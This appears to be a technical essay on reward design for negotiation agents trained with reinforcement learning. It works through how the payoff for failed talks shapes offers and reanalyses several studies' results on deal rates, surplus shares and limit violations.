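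Higa and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their agent's network receives the offers themselves and the time, but not the utility function, so it learns which terms are valuable only from the reward at the end. In principle, an owner who couldn't write down a utility function could score each completed deal instead.

In the experiments, a weighted-sum utility function still produced the reward. If its weights had been wrong, the agent would have learned the wrong preferences. A person replacing the formula would have to score at least 12,500 negotiations, because training lasted 500,000 steps and each negotiation allowed the agent at most 40 turns. A model that predicted the person's scores could reduce this work, but that model would itself be an estimated utility function.

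Higa and colleagues also suggest that their approach suits ordinal utilities, where the owner can rank deals but can't say how much better one is than another. A ranking isn't enough to decide how much risk to take. The buyer in the running example prefers paying 75 to paying 95, and either to no deal, but this doesn't determine whether a 60% chance of paying 75 is better than a 95% chance of paying 95. The agent needs numerical utilities to choose, and different numbers with the same ranking can lead to different offers.

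If the agent's inputs leave out the utility function, the agent also has to learn again from new rewards whenever its owner's preferences change, such as when the storage firm starts to care more about capacity. The agent that Renting and colleagues trained receives the weights as part of its state, so it can negotiate for an owner with different preferences without retraining, but only if that owner can supply the weights.

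## What the agent should receive when there is no deal

An offer of 75 was best for the buyer with a budget of 100, but only because a failed negotiation counted as 0. The designer chooses that number too. Write d for the no-deal payoff, in the same units as the surplus. An offer of x then has an expected return of

E[G] = p(x) × (100 − x) + (1 − p(x)) × d = d + p(x) × (100 − d − x)

The first d is the same for every offer, so it doesn't affect which offer is best. The rest is the expected surplus of a buyer whose budget is 100 − d. A reward of −50 for failing to reach a deal therefore makes the buyer behave exactly as if its owner had set its budget at 150 instead of 100.

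### The worst deal worth taking

Suppose the seller names a final price and the buyer can only accept it or let the talks fail. The buyer should accept any price that leaves it a surplus greater than the no-deal payoff, d. It should accept anything below 80 when d = 20, below 100 when d = 0, and below 150 when d = −50. The agent therefore learns d as its reservation value.

If the buyer makes the last offer itself, the payoff changes how much risk it takes.

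| No-deal payoff | Offer of 60 | Offer of 75 | Offer of 95 | Offer of 110 | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.00 | 23.00 | 5.75 | −10.00 | 60 |
| 0 | 12.00 | 15.00 | 4.75 | −10.00 | 75 |
| −50 | −23.00 | −5.00 | 2.25 | −10.00 | 95 |
| −300 | −198.00 | −105.00 | −10.25 | −10.00 | 110 |

The buyer offers 60 when d is above 10, 75 when d is between 10 and about −29, and 95 when d is between about −29 and −295. Below −295, it goes over budget and offers 110. Raising the offer from 75 to 95 lowers expected surplus by 10.25 and the risk of failure by 35 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if d is below −10.25 / 0.35, or about −29. Raising it from 95 to 110 lowers expected surplus by 14.75 and the risk by only 5 points, so d must be below −14.75 / 0.05, or −295.

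A much smaller negative payoff is enough to cause bad deals when the seller makes the final demand. With d = −50, the buyer would never offer 110, because an offer of 95 fails only one time in twenty. But it would accept a final demand of 149, because refusing makes failure certain. Testing only the agent's own offers could miss this problem.

The no-deal payoff d also affects earlier turns. Suppose the buyer has received a price but can still refuse it and make one last offer, with the same chances as before. Refusing is worth the highest number in the table's row for that d, so the buyer should accept any price below 74 when d is 20, below 85 when d is 0, and below 97.75 when d is −50.

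### Payoffs in use

Researchers have chosen quite different values.

| Reward design | Agreement | No deal | Deal or offer beyond the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | Utility, up to 1 | −1 | Limit applies to the target utility |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Utility, from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | No separate penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | Surplus share, from 0 to 1 | 0 | Up to −1 |
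| Bergemann and colleagues | Surplus share, from 0 to 1, plus marks for form | 0 | 0 |

How severe a payoff of −1 is depends on the utility scale. If a designer gives the example buyer a utility of 1 for a free purchase and 0 for paying its whole budget, −1 represents a surplus of −100 and −0.3 represents −30. The buyer offers 95 with either payoff, though with −0.3 it only narrowly prefers that offer. If a price of 60 already earns a utility of 1, the same payoffs represent surpluses of −40 and −12. The buyer then still offers 95 with −1 but returns to 75 with −0.3.

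The −1 that Sengupta and colleagues use for failed negotiations can make an agent too cautious for its owner. Suppose the owner's reservation value is 0.50, and the agent can either aim for a utility of 0.55 and get a deal 90% of the time, or aim for 0.80 and get one 60% of the time. If failures count at their real value of 0.50, the higher target yields 0.68 on average and the lower one 0.545. If failures count as −1 in training, the higher target yields 0.08 and the lower one 0.395, so the agent learns to aim for 0.55. That is still above the owner's reservation value, but it gives up most of the gain the owner could expect from the higher target.

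Tabacof and Joglekar fixed the payoff for no deal before any training and never tuned it. In their prompts, they tell each party that a deal above its reservation value is better than no deal. The reward goes further by scoring no deal lower than even the worst contract. They subtract the 0.3 on the first turn and add it back if a deal follows, so that a negotiation cut short by accident also counts as a failure.

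*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by a group that overlaps with Liu and colleagues, also penalizes the agent for breaching a limit. The seller receives a negative reward for proposing or accepting a price below its cost.

### Paying the value of the best alternative

A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) is what it would do if the talks failed. If the agent's owner knows the value of that alternative, it is a natural choice for d. If another seller offers the example buyer the same item for 85, failing to agree here still leaves a surplus of 15, so the buyer should hold out at 60. If the other seller charges 95, failing leaves only 5, and the buyer should offer 75. The better offer changes at an outside price of 90. An uncertain alternative is worth less. If there is a 50% chance that the item at 85 is still available, d is 7.5 and the buyer should offer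 75.

Bakker and colleagues used this kind of reward in 2019, when they gave their agent its reservation value after a failure. If there is no discounting, a designer can get the same result by subtracting the reservation value from every deal and giving 0 for failure. With discounting, a failure reward of 0.2 shrinks with every turn of delay, which gives the agent a reason to leave hopeless talks early. If the reward is 0, delay doesn't change it, so the agent may as well stay until the deadline.

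If the alternative varies, it has to be part of the state. Suppose it is worth 30 in half of the buyer's negotiations and 0 in the other half, and the buyer can't see which. The buyer learns as if d were 15 and always offers 60. That is the right offer when the alternative is worth 30, but when it is worth 0, the buyer earns 12 and could have earned 15.

In a market with several buyers, a seller's alternative to a deal can emerge during the talks. A seller with a cost of 60 and a bid of 90 from one buyer has a surplus of 30 to fall back on while it bargains with the next, but only as long as the first buyer stays. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* gives its seller too few messages to exhaust every conversation, so improving the alternative with one buyer leaves fewer messages for using it with another. Untrained language models handled this badly, tending to settle on the current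 highest bid without finding out whether another buyer had a larger budget.

Bergemann and colleagues describe quitting in their simulator as exercising the BATNA and value it at zero for both sides. Zero is a sensible value for quitting because they measure surplus relative to a limit that changes with every item. The problem is that other outcomes also earn zero.

### The same payoff for walking away and losing money

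Bergemann and colleagues give a deal beyond an agent's limit a utility of minus infinity in their formal description of the game, but their training reward gives it 0 on the surplus term, the same as walking away.

The other reward terms don't distinguish a losing deal from walking away. Suppose a seller with a cost of 120 refuses bids of 80 and 90 and then accepts 100, losing 20. All its messages are valid, and it hasn't accepted a bid worse than one it refused, so it earns the full 1.5 for form and consistency. A seller that walks away after equally valid messages also earns 1.5. If all eight negotiations in a group end in one of these two ways, the model learns nothing from them. About 35% of the sampled negotiations had no zone of possible agreement, so this problem affected a large part of the training.

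Bergemann and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 14-billion-parameter (14B) models before training, after the warm start on examples, and after training with the rewards. The results below are from negotiations against GPT-4.1, their training opponent, over 400 items with a zone of possible agreement. The last column multiplies the deal rate by the surplus share, which gives a rough average of the surplus term, counting failed negotiations as zero.

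| Model and role | Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Untrained | 70.0% | 22.4% | 0.16 |
| | After examples | 86.3% | 40.8% | 0.35 |
| | After rewards | 69.8% | 20.4% | 0.14 |
| 8B seller | Untrained | 80.0% | 32.5% | 0.26 |
| | After examples | 70.3% | 60.6% | 0.43 |
| | After rewards | 78.3% | 31.7% | 0.25 |
| 14B buyer | Untrained | 97.3% | 23.3% | 0.23 |
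| | After examples | 71.8% | 44.8% | 0.32 |
| | After rewards | 95.5% | 22.0% | 0.21 |
| 14B seller | Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 0.38 |
| | After examples | 49.3% | 58.0% | 0.29 |
| | After rewards | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.40 |

The 14B seller shows the pattern most clearly. The examples halved its deal rate and raised its share of the surplus, and the rewards reversed both changes.

After training with rewards, the 8B seller also sold below cost as often as it had before any training. In 400 negotiations with no zone of possible agreement, it sold below cost to GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.5% after training on examples and 4.0% after training with rewards. It did this even though its prompt forbids deals with negative utility and tells it to check every price first. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%.

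Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward used in reinforcement learning for pushing the models towards closing deals. A deal can earn something on the surplus term, while walking away always earns zero. In their summary, the models learned to hold out for good terms from the examples and to close from the rewards.

### Whether the reward was to blame

The explanation fits the 14B seller well. After the examples, it was failing to close half of its negotiations. Closing nearly all of them at a lower share, as a surplus reward should teach it to do, raised its average from 0.29 to 0.40.

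A push towards closing deals explains the other three cases poorly. Their average share fell during reinforcement learning, against the same opponent they were training with, although they were rewarded directly for that share. The 8B buyer is the hardest case, because a push towards closing deals can't explain why rewards cut its deal rate from 86.3% to 69.8%. Its share of each deal also halved.

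Zero is also the correct payoff for walking away when the reward measures surplus. It leads the example buyer to offer 75 and risk getting no deal, rather than take any deal it can get. The lack of a penalty for deals made at a loss could explain why the 8B seller broke its limit again, but it can't explain why the models gave up surplus in negotiations where a good deal was available.

Several other causes are possible. For example, a model can get up to 1.5 of the maximum 2.5 from the marks for valid and consistent messages, so its total reward could have risen while its surplus fell. Bergemann and colleagues don't report those marks for each stage of training, so readers can't check this from the paper.

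The way the program handled long conversations may also have favoured haste. When a negotiation exceeded the memory limit, the program ended it and gave it a total of 0, compared with 1.5 for a tidy walk-away. The model did not learn directly from the overlong conversation, but the 0 still lowered its group's average. If the other seven negotiations earned 1.5 each, all seven would get an advantage of about +0.38, including any that ended in a losing deal. At the start of training, about 3.2% of negotiations exceeded the limit. If these were spread randomly across groups, about 23% of groups contained at least one.

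Most puzzlingly, the models returned almost exactly to where they began. Against GPT-4.1, all eight deal rates and surplus shares ended within about two percentage points of the untrained model's. Two opposing pressures could cancel out this closely, but for that to happen across two model sizes and two roles would be a coincidence. The reinforcement-learning runs may instead have kept little from the examples for a reason unrelated to the reward.

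The paper's description of training adds to the doubt. The paper reports that successful negotiations were rare at first, while the model was still learning to write valid commands, and that limit violations then fell from over 30% to under 5%. A model already trained on the examples should have started well past that point, since in the tests it reached deals in at least 49% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 and broke its limit in at most 0.5%. The untrained models don't match the description either, because they never broke their limits in more than 4% of negotiations.

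No run changed only the reward, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Bergemann and colleagues call the experiment a pilot study and propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit. Retraining the 8B seller with that penalty as the only change would show whether it stops the violations. Explaining the lost surplus would require a different test, such as a run without the marks for form.

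### A buyer that pays for breaking its limit

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer under a reward that does separate walking away from overpaying. For a deal at price P, a buyer with budget B facing a seller with cost C earns

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Quitting and running out of turns both earn 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation at once with −1, as does a badly formatted reply.

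The absolute value in the formula prevents the buyer from being rewarded for a loss when the seller's cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 100, the seller's cost is 120 and the buyer pays 120. Dividing −20 by −20 would give a perfect reward of 1 for a loss of 20. With the absolute value, the reward is −1. Every deal in these cases gets the same reward of −1, although Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as graded. The seller can't go below its cost, so any deal exceeds the budget by at least the full gap between the two, and the reward is limited to a minimum of −1.

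The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and an untrained copy of the same model played the seller. Each of 60 training steps used 512 negotiations of up to six rounds. The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

- In the first 12 steps, it learned to open much lower.
- From step 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers kept refusing, and its deal rate hit its lowest point.
- From step 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers a little and the deals came back.
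- From step 30 on, it lowered its openings again, but this time its deal rate stayed near 90%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The untrained model had spent its whole $56 budget on a beauty product. For the same product, the trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25, and then paid $30 after calling that its best offer.

The payoff of 0 probably made it easier for the buyer to get through the second phase. In a deadlock it lost only the surplus it might have had, and a few very cheap deals made up for many failures. With a payoff of −1, the buyer would have returned to safe offers much sooner after the same run of failures.

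On 128 new products, training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.01 to 0.77 and its deal rate from 73% to 92%. Its share of the surplus per deal rose from 24% to 84%. It offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations before training and 0.1% after. Most of that drop came within the first few steps, as one would expect from a penalty of −1.

When the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, the average reward rose from −0.44 towards 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the buyer learned to quit when no good deal existed. The reward alone isn't enough to show this, because a buyer that haggles until time runs out also receives 0. These negotiations stayed longer than the others, with the buyer exploring for some time before it quit. A small penalty for each round would encourage it to quit sooner.

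This result is also evidence against the idea that the zero reward for walking away caused the earlier failure. Liu and colleagues used the same zero and the same positive reward for surplus, and their buyer's share more than tripled. But the two experiments differ in much more than the penalty. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, skipped the training on examples, trained only buyers, chose a weaker opponent, made updates at least ten times larger and didn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy. They also didn't run a version without the −1 penalty.

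### A payoff below every contract

Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty of −0.3 for failing to reach a deal did little to push sellers towards agreement, although such a penalty should have that effect. They trained four Gemma 4 models and scored each on 1,152 negotiations, where the score was the utility of the deal, or −0.3 if there was none. They trained every size at the same learning rate, then repeated the training at three times that rate with fewer updates.

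| Model size | Untrained deal rate | Untrained score | Gain at the shared rate | Gain at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 93.9% | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 99.7% | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 100.0% | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 100.0% | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the shared rate, larger models gained more. Much of that pattern disappeared at the higher rate, where the 4.5B model gained the most. The two smaller models also have a different architecture, and each combination of size and rate had only one training run, so the experiment doesn't show that size caused the difference in gains. The trained 12B seller outscored Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role, but the untrained 12B model already scored as high as they did.

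The three larger sellers almost never incurred the 0.3 penalty, so nearly all their improvement came from better terms. At the shared rate, the buyer lost most of what the seller gained: 88% for the 12B seller and 93% for the 31B seller. At the higher rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, because the two sides found more trades that helped both.

At the shared rate, the smallest model's deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, while its utility per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496. Whether this is an improvement depends on the payoff the agent receives when there is no deal.

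| No-deal payoff | Untrained 2.3B seller | Trained 2.3B seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.451 |
| −0.3 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| −1 | 0.379 | 0.360 |

With a no-deal payoff of 0, training helped by about 0.01, and with −1 it did harm. The break-even payoff is about −0.35, very close to the value Tabacof and Joglekar happened to choose, which partly explains why they reported almost no gain.

They also trained the 2.3B model at ten times the shared rate. Its deal rate fell further, to 87.6%, and its utility per deal rose to 0.582. In the negotiations it lost, it repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns. Even when a penalty makes failure worse than the worst contract, an agent may not seek agreement if holding out earns enough in the other negotiations.

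### Unfamiliar opponents

An agent learns from its no-deal payoff how much risk to take with the opponents it trains against. If a new opponent walks away more readily, the same policy takes more risk than the reward justifies.

Bergemann and colleagues also tested their models against o3-mini, which none of them had met in training. As with GPT-4.1, training on examples raised the 8B buyer's share, from 11% to 36%, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 12%. The buyer therefore didn't lose surplus only because it had learned habits suited to one opponent. In negotiations without a zone of possible agreement, the 8B seller broke its limit against o3-mini in 26 cases (6.5%), compared with 16 (4.0%) before any training, a difference that could be due to chance.

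The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained negotiated with a much stronger seller (GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on) and with three versions of its usual seller that had hostile or manipulative instructions.

| Seller | Untrained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 77% |
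| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 40% |

The trained buyer still earned more than every other model tested, including GPT-5.4 as a buyer, but it failed to reach a deal much more often than it had in training. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% of its negotiations and earned 0.18. An owner who loses nothing when a negotiation fails should prefer the trained buyer. The ranking would reverse only if the loss from a failed negotiation were about 1.4 times the whole gain from the trade.

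Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper reports 0.41 as both the trained buyer's surplus share and its reward against GPT-5.4, although a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If 0.41 is its share of completed deals, the reward should be about 0.31, which would still be the highest. The paper also reports two different rewards for the GPT-5.4 buyer against the insulting seller, 0.13 and 0.23, both below the trained buyer's 0.50.

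*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* reports that its seller's strategies carried over to buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets.

Tabacof and Joglekar measured all their reported gains against two buyers the sellers hadn't trained with: GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, which doesn't. The 2.3B seller with the highest learning rate gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing measurable against Claude Sonnet 5, so its refusals worked on only one family of buyers. Its overall gain of 0.050 doesn't show this difference, or the defect that left stray code in 92% of its messages. The 31B seller trained at three times the shared learning rate did equally well against both buyers.

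New subject matter was harder. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training, and only two of the eight gains they measured there were clearly above zero: the 12B seller's at the shared rate and the 2.3B seller's at three times that rate. With 128 negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed gains of 0.03.
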